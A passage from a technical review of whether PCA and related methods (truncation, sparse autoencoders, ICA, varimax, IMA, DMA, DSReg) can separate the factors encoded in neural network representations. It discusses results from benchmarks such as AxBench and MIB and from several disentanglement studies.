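The drop for the Sérsic index is no larger than we would expect from having fewer axes. The drop for size is larger, but discarding axes could explain part of it. Several of the original axes barely varied, and Howie and colleagues note that some of these may still correlate with the measurements. Removing them without rotating the others might therefore also have lowered the count. Comparing the 11 components with the 11 original axes that had the most variance would show how much the rotation itself contributed.

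Size became more concentrated, mostly in the first component. In one run, the third component had a distance correlation of 0.69 with the Sérsic index. Across runs, however, up to three components were related to that index, and no particular one encoded it consistently. Axis ratio and position angle remained spread over many components. The components had roughly equal variances, as we would expect from a VAE, so PCA could not reliably determine their directions.

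The study had no ground-truth factors. Its measurements correlate with one another, and Howie and colleagues caution that they are not directly comparable with the axes. The study therefore shows that fewer axes relate to each measurement after PCA, which is closer to completeness than to disentanglement.

### PCA inside an autoencoder

*PCA-VAE* (Lu, Koyun et al., 2026) builds PCA into the network. A PCA layer projects the encoder's features onto principal directions, which it updates during training. Despite the name, the model adds no noise and has no penalty towards unit variance, so its components can have clearly different variances. This avoids the tie problem of ordinary VAEs, but nothing in the training makes the factor directions orthogonal.

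Lu and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 celebrity portraits without labels. Their numerical results measure only the quality of the rebuilt images, which was better than that of several competing autoencoders. As with linear autoencoders, these results cannot show whether the axes are meaningful. The decoder receives only the projection of h onto the subspace that the principal directions span, and rotating the directions within that subspace does not change the projection.

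The evidence for interpretability comes from varying the first five components one at a time for a single face. Lu and colleagues describe the effects as changes in background brightness, head pose, masculine or feminine appearance, shading and amount of hair. They judged these effects by eye and did not compute a disentanglement score.

Their supplement also describes two components that mix attributes. Lowering the eighth component tended to make the face sadder and more masculine, while raising it often made the face smile and look more feminine. The tenth combined sunglasses with a more masculine appearance. Lu and colleagues say the mixing arises because these attributes occur together in the photographs. If so, the attributes are correlated, and PCA could not have given each its own component.

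## What is lost when low-variance components are dropped?

Even when PCA gives every factor its own component, a researcher who keeps only the leading components may discard some of the factors. This risk comes entirely from dropping components, because the change of axes before that step can be reversed using z = m + Uy.

Truncation keeps the components with the most variance, so a factor is preserved if it causes enough variance in the representation, regardless of how much it matters to the network's computation or to researchers.

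### Three factors and two components

Suppose a representation has three axes, each equal to a different factor, and the factors are uncorrelated with variances 10, 1 and 0.1 (11.1 in total). PCA leaves these axes unchanged, apart from possible sign flips. The table shows how well a linear readout recovers each factor.

| Components kept | Share of variance | R², factor 1 | R², factor 2 | R², factor 3 |
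|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.1% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A researcher who wants to keep 95% of the variance would stop at two components and lose the third factor completely. Inputs with factor values (3, −1, 0.3) and (3, −1, −0.3) then have identical scores, so no later model, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish them.

Before truncation, the third factor was still usable. The next layer of a network could multiply its axis by ten, which would raise its variance from 0.1 to 10 and make it as prominent as the first. Only noise limits how well the factor can be recovered. If every axis also had noise of variance 0.01, a linear readout would still recover the third factor with an R² of 0.1/0.11 = 0.91. Truncation can therefore discard a readable factor, because it compares the factor's variance with that of the other factors rather than with the noise.

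Dropping low-variance components is harmless if they contain only noise, and can even help a later model. The share of variance is the same whether the dropped components contain noise or a factor, so it can't be used to tell whether a factor has been lost.

### Why keeping 95% of the variance guarantees nothing about the factors

The matrix W from the earlier derivation shows what truncation does to each factor. Its entry (j, i) is the correlation between factor j and score i. Because the scores are uncorrelated, the R² for factor j from the first k scores is a sum of squared correlations:

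R²ⱼ = Wⱼ₁² + Wⱼ₂² + … + Wⱼₖ².

If the factors are uncorrelated and linearly encoded without noise, the R² values of all K factors add up to K before truncation. Keeping only k components lowers the total to k, whatever share of the variance they hold, because every column of W has length one.

The directions of the factors determine which ones lose information. If the directions are orthogonal and the factors contribute different amounts of variance, the weakest factors disappear and the others stay intact. Keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance then preserves every factor that contributes more than 5%, but may drop those that contribute less.

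When the factor directions are not orthogonal, dropping low-variance components can lose information about large factors too. Suppose two factors each contribute half of the variance and their directions are 26 degrees apart. The component variances are then in the ratio 1.9 to 0.1, so the first component holds 95% of the variance. Keeping only that component reduces R² from 1 to 0.5 for both factors, because the component is proportional to the sum of the two standardised factors.

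Some researchers measure interpretability by the number of components needed to reach a given share of variance. *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) counts the components that reach 90% in a classifier's last hidden layer and treats a lower count as a sign of more concentrated structure. The three-factor representation above needs only one component. If we rescaled its axes to equal variance, it would need three, although each axis would still track exactly one factor. The count measures how concentrated the variance is and doesn't show whether the representation is disentangled.

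A more useful check is to fit a linear readout for each factor twice, once on all D components and once on the k that remain, and compare R² on held-out inputs. In the three-factor example, R² goes from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0), showing that the third factor was lost. If R² was already low with all the components, the encoder did not encode that factor linearly, so truncation did not cause the low score. A disentanglement score cannot replace this check, because DCI disentanglement can stay at its maximum when factors are missing.

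### Which features get little variance

In a variational autoencoder, the variance law partly protects the learned factors. Truncation removes the unused axes first, then the factors that the encoder represents imprecisely. Other networks need not follow this law, and some methods whiten the representation during training, which gives all components equal variance, so PCA cannot rank them.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, measured how much variance networks give to features that are equally important by design. In their simplest experiment, a small network received 32 binary inputs and had to report two independent features, one at each output. The easy feature was the value of a single input. The hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned both perfectly,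 but in the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%, according to Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*.

Lampinen and colleagues plotted the first two principal components of the network's representation and found two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and almost no trace of the hard feature. When they kept only those two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature remained perfect, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance and stayed there until they kept at least four. Training on additional easy features moved the hard feature into even later components.

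The network still used the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues computed the average difference between representations with and without the feature, then shifted other representations along it. This flipped the network's answer about the hard feature for every test input, and changed its answer about the easy feature only when the shift was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller shift than the easy one. Its two values lie closer together in the representation, which lowers its variance, but the output layer can still separate them.

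Complexity was not the only influence:

- **Learning order.** Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.
- **Frequency.** Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that networks learn common features earlier. Part of the gap is simple arithmetic, because a yes-or-no feature with frequency p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and 0.25 at 50%.
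- **Output format.** In transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, features that the model had to report earlier in its output generally explained more variance. So did features with more possible values.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict for a new network. In ordinary convolutional networks, on images of single objects, colour took up the most variance and was the easiest feature to learn. In residual networks, which add connections that skip layers, shape took up the most, although colour was still the easiest to learn. When the images had three objects and the questions changed, colour and texture took up more variance than shape in both types. In some small networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the hard feature took up slightly more variance than the easy one.

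All these networks were trained with labels for every feature. The experiments therefore show that a feature's variance may not match its importance, but they don't show how much variance each factor would have in the representation of an encoder trained without labels.

### Simplified models that mislead

A truncated representation may also pass a test on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to predict which closing bracket came next in sequences of nested brackets of 20 types. A transformer does this partly through attention, comparing vectors called queries and keys to determine which earlier positions to use.

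Friedman and colleagues used a method closely related to PCA truncation, projecting the second layer's queries and keys onto their leading singular vectors, computed from 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket structures seen in training. On unseen structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A larger model, trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages, showed similar gaps.

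Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may happen because the harder cases depend on complex features with little variance. Whatever the reason, a readout test after truncation should include inputs that differ from those used to fit PCA.

Severe truncation is sometimes harmless. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) reports that a network recovered most of its performance from a subset of its principal components. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reduced language-model representations to 64 components before using them to detect rhetorical questions. This changed AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, by less than one percentage point across models and layers.

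That test used a "difference-in-means" detector, which weights each component by the difference δ between the averages of the two classes. For equally common classes, this difference contributes δ²/4 to the component's variance. A component with little variance can therefore have only a small δ, so the detector nearly ignores it even before truncation. Logistic regression can give such a component a large weight. The paper used the result to justify truncation for logistic regression too, but the difference-in-means detector's small loss does not show that logistic regression would also lose little.

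### More features than dimensions

So far we have assumed that the representation has at least as many axes as factors. Many researchers think language models violate this assumption. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model packs many concept directions densely into its representation, so they are not fully orthogonal. Individual axes then respond to several unrelated concepts.

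When a representation has more features than axes, PCA has too few components to give each feature its own, even without truncation. If K uncorrelated features are each predicted linearly from all D components, their R² values add up to at most D, so the average is at most D/K. The same limit applies to the original axes, so no linear readout from them can fully recover every feature either.

The smallest example has three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the plane has the same variance in every direction. PCA then returns two arbitrary perpendicular axes, and a linear readout from both axes recovers each feature with an R² of 0.67.

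The features may still be recoverable if they are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If each feature is zero or positive and no input activates more than one, the points lie along three rays from the origin. A non-linear rule can then identify the active feature by finding the nearest ray. But if the three features are equally common and equally strong, the variance is still the same in every direction, so PCA cannot find the rays.

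Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, aim to exploit this sparsity. An SAE expands a representation x into a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and rebuilds x from the active ones. Jørgensen and Hansen give a typical training objective:

squared reconstruction error + λ × number of active features.

Here λ sets how heavily the loss penalizes active features. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions need not be orthogonal. However, Lampinen and colleagues warn that the squared error rewards an SAE for reconstructing high-variance features, so an SAE, like PCA, may neglect weak features that matter to the network.

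*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides a language model's representations into as many as 32,000 regions and uses factor analysis to fit a ten-dimensional subspace to each, instead of using one set of directions for the whole space. This allows far more directions in total than the representation has axes. Within each region, however, the data determine the subspace's axes only up to a rotation, so they are as ambiguous as PCA's axes when components have equal variance.

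### PCA in AxBench

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare PCA with SAEs and supervised methods on language models, but neither computes a disentanglement score. A direction can detect or steer a concept well while also responding to other concepts, and several axes together can isolate a concept that no single axis isolates.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that each produce one direction per concept. It used two Gemma-2 models at two layers each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 generated training texts, half of which expressed it. The detection test measured how well the projection of new texts onto the direction separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The steering test added a multiple of the direction to the model's representations as the model wrote. Another language model then graded the writing from 0 to 2 for the presence of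 the concept, for fluency and for how well it followed the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so one poor grade lowers it sharply.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting the model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

PCA did worse than SAEs at both detection and steering in all four layers. It was slightly better than the linear probe at steering but far worse at detection, so success on one test does not imply success on the other.

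"PCA" in this benchmark means only the first principal component of the texts that express the concept. That component follows whatever varies most among those texts, which may be their grammar or topic. Subtracting their average before running PCA also removes their average difference from other texts, which is what the difference-in-means method uses. Wu and colleagues found no significant change when they ran PCA on all the texts instead, but they still used only one component. Their result is good evidence that the highest-variance direction usually doesn't represent the concept, but it provides little evidence about whether a later component does.

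The choice of feature matters for SAEs as well. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to select an SAE feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering did not improve. Jørgensen and Hansen later used the tags on Stack Exchange posts to match SAE features to concepts. Their SAEs steered almost as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting.

### PCA in MIB

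In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested PCA more fairly by separating the change of axes from the selection of components. They rotated a model's internal vectors onto the principal directions, then used labelled data to learn which components to select for a given variable, so a low-variance component could be selected like any other. They selected from the original axes and from SAE features in the same way.

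The test replaces the selected components' values with those from another input and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. For example, 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, while 30 + 47 does not. If the selected components encode whether to carry a one, copying their values from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32.

The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes, averaged over layers, for five of the 20 combinations of variable and model. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method that learns its own orthogonal directions for each variable. "Whole vector" means replacing the entire vector. ARC contains school science questions, MCQA contains simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and RAVEL contains questions about cities.

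| Variable, task and model | DAS | Original axes | PCA | SAE | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, ARC, Gemma-2 | 88 | 82 | 78 | 70 | 63 |
| Answer position, ARC, Llama-3.1 | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Answer letter, MCQA, Gemma-2 | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |
| Continent, RAVEL, Gemma-2 | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Carried one, addition, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

PCA scored 8 to 17 points higher than SAEs on all four ARC combinations and 1 to 3 points lower on the six RAVEL combinations. Its worst results were for the answer letter in MCQA, where it scored lower than even the whole vector on all three models.

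Mueller and colleagues suspect that MCQA had too little data for PCA. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) lists only 110 training questions. A few hundred vectors can vary in at most a few hundred directions, but the smaller Gemma-2 model's vectors have 2,304 dimensions. We suggest that PCA may have left most of the space without components, in effect truncating it because the sample was small. This would also explain how PCA could do worse than replacing the whole vector.

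The comparison between PCA and the original axes bears most directly on disentanglement, because the two differ only in the choice of axes. PCA scored higher in only three of the 20 combinations, each time narrowly. RAVEL is the most informative task here, because half of its questions test whether the replacement leaves a different attribute unchanged. On all six RAVEL combinations, PCA scored 3 to 6 points below the original axes, so rotating to the principal directions made the attributes slightly harder to isolate. DAS, which also uses orthogonal directions, beat both on every RAVEL combination, which shows that better orthogonal directions existed than the ones PCA chose by variance.

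No method did well on the variable for the carried 1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute this variable, or may encode it non-linearly. Non-linear encoding seems to matter for some variables in the benchmark, since Arad and colleagues report that a team made substantial gains with non-linear projections, which no rotation of the axes can reproduce.

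## Which methods can separate factors that PCA leaves mixed?

DAS found better directions than PCA in that benchmark, but it learned them from labelled data. Several other methods look for better directions without labels. Most can start from whitened PCA scores, because whitening reduces any linear mixture of uncorrelated factors to a rotation. They then use something other than variance to find that rotation.

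### What whitening leaves undetermined

The component scores are y = ΣWᵀf, where f holds the standardised factors, W is an unknown orthogonal matrix, and Σ is the diagonal matrix of the scores' standard deviations. PCA whitening divides each score by its standard deviation, which cancels Σ and leaves Wᵀf. The whitened scores are therefore a rotation of the standardised factors, whatever the factors' variances and the angles between their directions.

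In the earlier oblique mixture, two factors of variance 1 had directions 45 degrees apart, and PCA returned the scores 0.92(v₁ + v₂) and 0.38(v₁ − v₂). Dividing these scores by their standard deviations, 1.31 and 0.54, gives 0.71(v₁ + v₂) and 0.71(v₁ − v₂). The factors' directions are now perpendicular to each other and 45 degrees from the axes.

Variance does not determine this last rotation, because every direction has variance one after whitening. A rotation of K factors has K(K − 1)/2 free angles, so ten factors leave 45 angles to find. Correlated factors are harder to separate because rotating whitened scores always gives uncorrelated axes, so a method for correlated factors has to search over all linear changes of axes.

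The methods in this table each add a different kind of information:

| Method | What it assumes about the factors | When it cannot find the axes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | They are independent, and at most one is Gaussian | Two or more factors are Gaussian |
| Varimax | Each affects only a few of the measured variables | Each affects most of the variables |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | Small changes in different factors alter the image in orthogonal ways | The relative strengths of these effects are the same in every image |
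| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | Small changes in different factors alter different pixels | The altered pixels overlap |
| Dependency-sparsity regularization (DSReg) | No two affect the same set of pixels across the dataset | Two factors affect the same set |

### ICA

A mixture of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves, and ICA uses this to find the rotation. One measure of the difference is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian and −1.2 for an evenly spread variable. If two evenly spread factors have variance one, an axis at angle θ to the first factor has an excess kurtosis of

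−1.2 × (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis of the data along an axis is −1.2 when the axis matches either factor and −0.6 when it lies halfway between them. An ICA algorithm can therefore separate the factors by rotating the axes until the excess kurtosis along them is as far from zero as possible. FastICA, a widely used algorithm, often replaces kurtosis with a measure that is less sensitive to outliers.

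*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) gives conditions under which PCA and ICA provably recover the factors. Unlike PCA, ICA can separate factors that have equal variances or non-orthogonal directions, but the factors must be independent and at most one can be Gaussian. ICA can handle one Gaussian factor because it can detect any mixture of that factor with another from the other factor's non-Gaussian distribution.

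ICA should therefore turn Hristov's rotated squares upright even if the two positions are tied in variance, because they are independent and evenly spread.

ICA also needs the representation to encode the factors linearly, and Nelson and colleagues give one reason why an autoencoder might do so. If an image shows a white square, moving the square slightly to the right changes the same number of pixels wherever it starts, so equal steps in position cause equal changes in the image. If the decoder also roughly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs the images perfectly, the code must match the factors up to a rotation and a small error. ICA can then find the rotation if the factors are independent and not Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly whether the decoder roughly preserves distances.

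They tested the idea on four datasets with plain autoencoders that had twice as many axes as there were factors. The table shows InfoM, which measures disentanglement:

| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Autoencoder + ICA | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
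| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

ICA made almost no difference on MPI3D, which contains photographs of a real robot. A linear readout recovered the factors less well there than on the other datasets, with an InfoE of 0.66, so ICA's assumption that the factors are encoded linearly may not hold.

Nelson and colleagues ran FastICA without whitening because about half the axes were unused and whitening would have amplified the noise in those axes. The gains therefore came from rotation alone. But Nelson and colleagues did not test PCA on the same codes, so the results do not show how much better ICA's rotation was than PCA's.

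The comparison with the β-VAE is also a best case, because Nelson and colleagues used the factor labels to select each model's settings. They took the β-VAE scores from an earlier study by Hsu and colleagues. QLAE, an autoencoder from that earlier study whose codes can take only a limited set of values, averaged 0.76 over the four datasets, well above the autoencoder with ICA.

### How much of PCA's gain comes from rescaling

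Nelson and colleagues did include PCA in a second experiment, on microscope images of cells. The images differ for biological reasons, such as an altered gene, and for technical reasons, such as the plate that held the cells. The representations came from OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder trained to fill in hidden parts of such images.

Boosted decision trees were trained to detect whether a gene had been altered, then tested on cells from other plates. The concentration score measures how concentrated the biological signal is. It is the AUROC from the most important features divided by the AUROC from the remaining features, minus one. The last column below shows the AUROC from all features, averaged over the six genes in the test.

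| Features | Concentration, top 25% | Top 33% | Top 50% | AUROC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.163 | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.69 |
| PCA-whitened | 0.332 | 0.307 | 0.314 | 0.72 |
| Whitened, then rotated at random | 0.287 | 0.280 | 0.235 | 0.70 |
| Whitened, then rotated by ICA | 0.386 | 0.372 | 0.334 | 0.73 |

Much of the gain from PCA whitening does not depend on PCA's particular directions. For the top quarter of features, PCA whitening raised concentration by 0.169, while whitening followed by a random rotation raised it by 0.124, or 73% as much. With the random rotation, the gain in concentration was 84% as large for the top third of features and 56% as large for the top half. The gain in AUROC was about half as large.

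Rescaling may not explain that part of the gain with decision trees. A tree splits a feature at a threshold, so multiplying the feature by a constant hardly affects the result. PCA scores should therefore do about as well without whitening as with it.

Rescaling matters when a rotation follows it. A few high-variance directions may dominate most of the original axes and obscure weaker signals. PCA puts the weaker signals on separate components, while whitening before a random rotation gives weak and strong signals the same average weight. Either could help a tree find a weak biological signal. We suggest this as an explanation, but testing it would require further controls, such as a random rotation without whitening.

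The choice of directions still mattered. With the top quarter of features, PCA scored 0.045 above the random rotation and ICA scored 0.099 above it. However, the data had no known factors, and the features that held the biological signal could also respond to other things.

### Why a Gaussian distribution hides the rotation

ICA fails when the whitened factors are all Gaussian, and so does every other method that looks only at the distribution of the representation. Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, explain why. The density of K independent Gaussian variables with variance one is proportional to

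exp(−|f|²/2),

which depends only on the distance of f from the origin. A rotation does not change that distance, so f and Uf have exactly the same distribution for every rotation U. Any score computed from the distribution alone must therefore be the same for the separated factors and for every rotated mixture of them.

A related result is the impossibility theorem for unsupervised disentanglement, which Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019. In the summary by Simon and colleagues, infinitely many sets of latent variables produce the same distribution of observations, so unlabelled data cannot identify the right one without further assumptions. One way to construct such a set from independent factors is as follows:

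1. Convert each factor to a Gaussian variable by matching percentiles, so that its median becomes 0, and so on.
2. Rotate the Gaussian variables.
3. Convert each rotated variable back to the distribution of one of the original factors.

The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the original factors, but each new variable depends on several of those factors. A decoder that first converts the new variables back to the original factors produces the same images.

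If the factors are Gaussian, steps 1 and 3 have no important effect and the mixture is a rotation. For other distributions, the mixture is non-linear. ICA can succeed with non-Gaussian factors because it assumes a linear mixture, which rules out this construction. Simon and colleagues' theorem on factors with orthogonal effects also adds an assumption, so it is compatible with the 2019 result, although they present it as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible.

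The penalty in a variational autoencoder brings its precise axes close to equal variance and pushes the codes towards a Gaussian distribution, so both PCA and ICA may fail to separate the factors.

### Varimax

Varimax, which Kaiser introduced in 1958, can avoid this problem by using the loadings, the weights that describe how the measured variables depend on the components. For whitened scores, the loadings are the entries of UΣ, and rotating the scores changes the loadings to UΣR. Setting R = Wᵀ gives B = UΣWᵀ, whose columns are the scaled factor directions.

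Without access to W, varimax chooses the rotation that maximises the variance of the squared loadings within each column, summed over the columns.

Suppose one factor affects the first two of four measured variables and another affects the last two. The loadings, row by row, are (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). The squared loadings in each column have a variance of 0.25, so the two variances sum to 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, every squared loading is 0.5 and the sum is zero. Varimax maximizes this sum, so it selects the separated factors over the rotated ones, even if the factors are Gaussian or have equal variances.

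The result of varimax depends on which variables are measured. If they are the axes of the representation, varimax favours components that each involve few of those axes. If there are also as many axes as factors and the loadings have unit length, varimax's best solution is the original axes, whether or not they were disentangled. Varimax could then undo a harmful rotation by PCA but could not separate factors that the original axes mixed.

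Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding*, tested PCA followed by varimax on simulated time series. By default, the simulations had ten hidden variables that influenced one another over time, and 100 measured variables that each depended on only one hidden variable. When all the relationships were linear, PCA with varimax had an MCC of at least 0.95 in every condition. It failed to recover the hidden variables when the measured variables depended on them non-linearly.

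Brouillard and colleagues also report that PCA needed the varimax step to recover the hidden variables in the linear case, even though the factor directions were orthogonal because no two hidden variables affected the same measured variable. PCA alone probably had difficulty because different hidden variables made similar contributions and were correlated through their influence on one another.

### IMA and DMA

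IMA and DMA also use the effects of the factors, but they compare how each image changes when different factors change slightly. IMA requires the changes from different factors to have a dot product of zero, while DMA requires them to affect different pixels. Moving the white square to the right adds white pixels at its right edge and removes them at its left edge, while enlarging it adds white pixels at all four edges. These changes overlap at the left and right edges, but their dot product is zero because the contributions of the two edges cancel. Horizontal position and size therefore meet the condition for IMA but not for DMA. Horizontal and vertical position meet both conditions, since one changes the left and right edges and the other changes the top and bottom.

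A researcher with a trained encoder usually cannot directly compute how each factor changes the image, because the process that generated the images is unknown. Leemann and colleagues instead use the encoder's gradients, which measure how strongly each axis responds to each pixel. They assume that the encoder's output is linear in the factors and unaffected by image changes that no factor could cause. The gradient of a correctly separated axis is then proportional to the change that its factor makes in the image.

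Their algorithm starts with a matrix J for each image, with one row of gradients for each axis. It looks for a matrix M such that the rows of MJ do not overlap, as follows:

1. Replace every entry of MJ by its absolute value and scale each row to length one.
2. Compute the dot products between the rows.
3. Adjust M to bring the dot products between different rows as close to zero as possible, averaged over images.

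This is the procedure for DMA. IMA leaves out the absolute values, so positive and negative overlaps can cancel. Neither method restricts the distribution of the factors, which may be correlated or Gaussian.

Like PCA, IMA can leave factors mixed when their eigenvalues are equal. The supplement by Leemann and colleagues gives an exact solution from two images. It whitens the gradients for one image, then finds the eigenvectors of the gradients' dot products for the other. These eigenvectors are unique only if each factor's effect changes in strength by a different ratio between the two images.

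The white square fails this test. Calculations by Nelson and colleagues imply that the squared effects of position and size are both proportional to the side of the square. Both effects therefore change by the same ratio between any two images, so IMA cannot distinguish position and size, suitably scaled, from a rotated mixture of them.

Leemann and colleagues confirmed these limits on two artificial datasets. In the first, three bars changed shade of grey and a fourth moved up and down. The factors altered different pixels, and DMA recovered them perfectly. IMA failed because the relative strengths of the effects never changed. In the second dataset, a single bar changed in colour, width and vertical position. The effects overlapped but were orthogonal, so IMA succeeded and DMA failed.

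They then trained four kinds of variational autoencoder on versions of Shapes3D in which one pair of its six factors was correlated. The table shows DCI scores, averaged over three choices of the correlated pair:

| Model | Original axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| FactorVAE | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
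| DIP-VAE | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

PCA lowered the score in all 12 combinations of model and correlated pair. This is some of the clearest evidence that PCA can damage a partly disentangled representation, since the number of axes stayed the same. The drop could come from the correlated factors or from near-ties in variance. DIP-VAE had the largest drop, which suggests that near-ties contributed, because its training penalty pushes the covariance matrix of the codes towards the identity, where all variances are equal. The comparison cannot separate the two causes because it has no version with uncorrelated factors.

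DMA beat the original axes in 11 of the 12 combinations, although its condition holds only roughly for Shapes3D. The exception was FactorVAE with correlated orientation and size, where DMA lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56.

In another test, the factors were Gaussian and one pair was correlated. IMA and DMA both scored about 0.145 higher than the β-VAE's own axes at correlations up to 0.85, while ICA deteriorated once the correlation exceeded 0.5.

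PCA did better on a network trained only to classify Shapes3D images into eight classes, with six axes in its representation:

| Correlation between two colour factors | Original axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Strong | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Strongest | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Nothing in this network's training favoured aligned axes, so there was little alignment for PCA to destroy. ICA was by far the best method when the colours were uncorrelated, probably because training on classification had grouped the representations into clusters, which are far from Gaussian. Its advantage shrank or disappeared when the colours were correlated.

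### LeJEPA and DSReg

Some recent networks are trained towards a distribution in which neither PCA nor ICA can separate the factors. LeJEPA, a training method from 2025, makes the representations of related images similar without reconstructing pixels. It also pushes the overall distribution towards independent Gaussians with variance one, to prevent the network from giving every image the same representation.

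Zheng and colleagues build on a theorem by Klindt and colleagues about what this training can recover. Suppose the factors z are themselves independent standard Gaussians and change from one video frame to the next according to

z⁺ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. If LeJEPA reaches the best possible loss, its representation is exactly Qz for some rotation Q. The reason is that linear functions of the factors are the most predictable. Their correlation between frames is ρ, while purely quadratic terms have only ρ² and cubic ones ρ³. But the theorem leaves Q unknown, and no method that uses only the distribution of Qz can find it.

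DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest dependencies between axes and pixels. Suppose one factor affects pixels 1 and 2, and another affects pixels 2 and 3. There are four dependencies when each axis matches one factor. If each axis mixes both factors, it generally affects all three pixels, and the total rises to six.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every factor, up to order and sign, under two conditions. First, no two factors can affect exactly the same set of pixels. The sets can overlap, and one can contain another, so a factor such as overall brightness can affect the whole image. Second, the effects of different factors must not cancel out.

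The second condition excludes purely linear images. For example, if pixel 1 equals v₁ + v₂ and pixel 2 equals v₂, the pixels have three dependencies on the factors. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees gives the axes a = 0.71(v₁ + v₂) and b = 0.71(v₁ − v₂). Pixel 1 now depends only on a, and pixel 2 depends on both, so the total is still three. If pixel 1 were v₁ + sin v₂ instead, it would depend on both a and b, and the rotation would raise the total to four. In simulations, a non-linear share of about 10% was enough to raise the MCC to 0.9.

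In practice, counting dependencies exactly is difficult, so the algorithm uses an approximation:

1. Whiten the representation and choose a sample of inputs.
2. For each of them, take its nearest neighbours and fit a linear regression that predicts the pixels from the representation. The coefficients estimate how each axis affects each pixel near that input.
3. Find the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients, averaged over the sample.

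The procedure works without factor labels and leaves the encoder unchanged, but it requires access to the images. Each regression must use more neighbours than the representation has axes. Zheng and colleagues recommend 1.5 times as many neighbours as axes, which would mean 1,500 neighbours for 1,000 axes.

They first tested it on simulated Gaussian factors with a known random rotation. A linear readout recovered the factors perfectly in every case, but the MCC scores differed:

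| Change of axes | MCC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Random rotation | 0.64 |
| PCA | 0.62 |
| Varimax | 0.64 |
| FastICA | 0.64 |
| DSReg | 0.90 |

PCA, varimax and FastICA did no better than a random rotation, as expected from the theory. Varimax failed because Zheng and colleagues applied it to the representation's values rather than to the pixel loadings. DSReg scored below 1 because choosing a rotation by the sum of absolute coefficients sometimes selects a slightly mixed one that the exact count would rule out.

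The next test used a trained LeJEPA encoder and Shapes3D images with factor values drawn from Gaussian distributions. DSReg raised the MCC from 0.640 to 0.921, DCI disentanglement from 0.298 to 0.901 and MIG from 0.069 to 0.419. The linear-readout R² stayed at 0.861.

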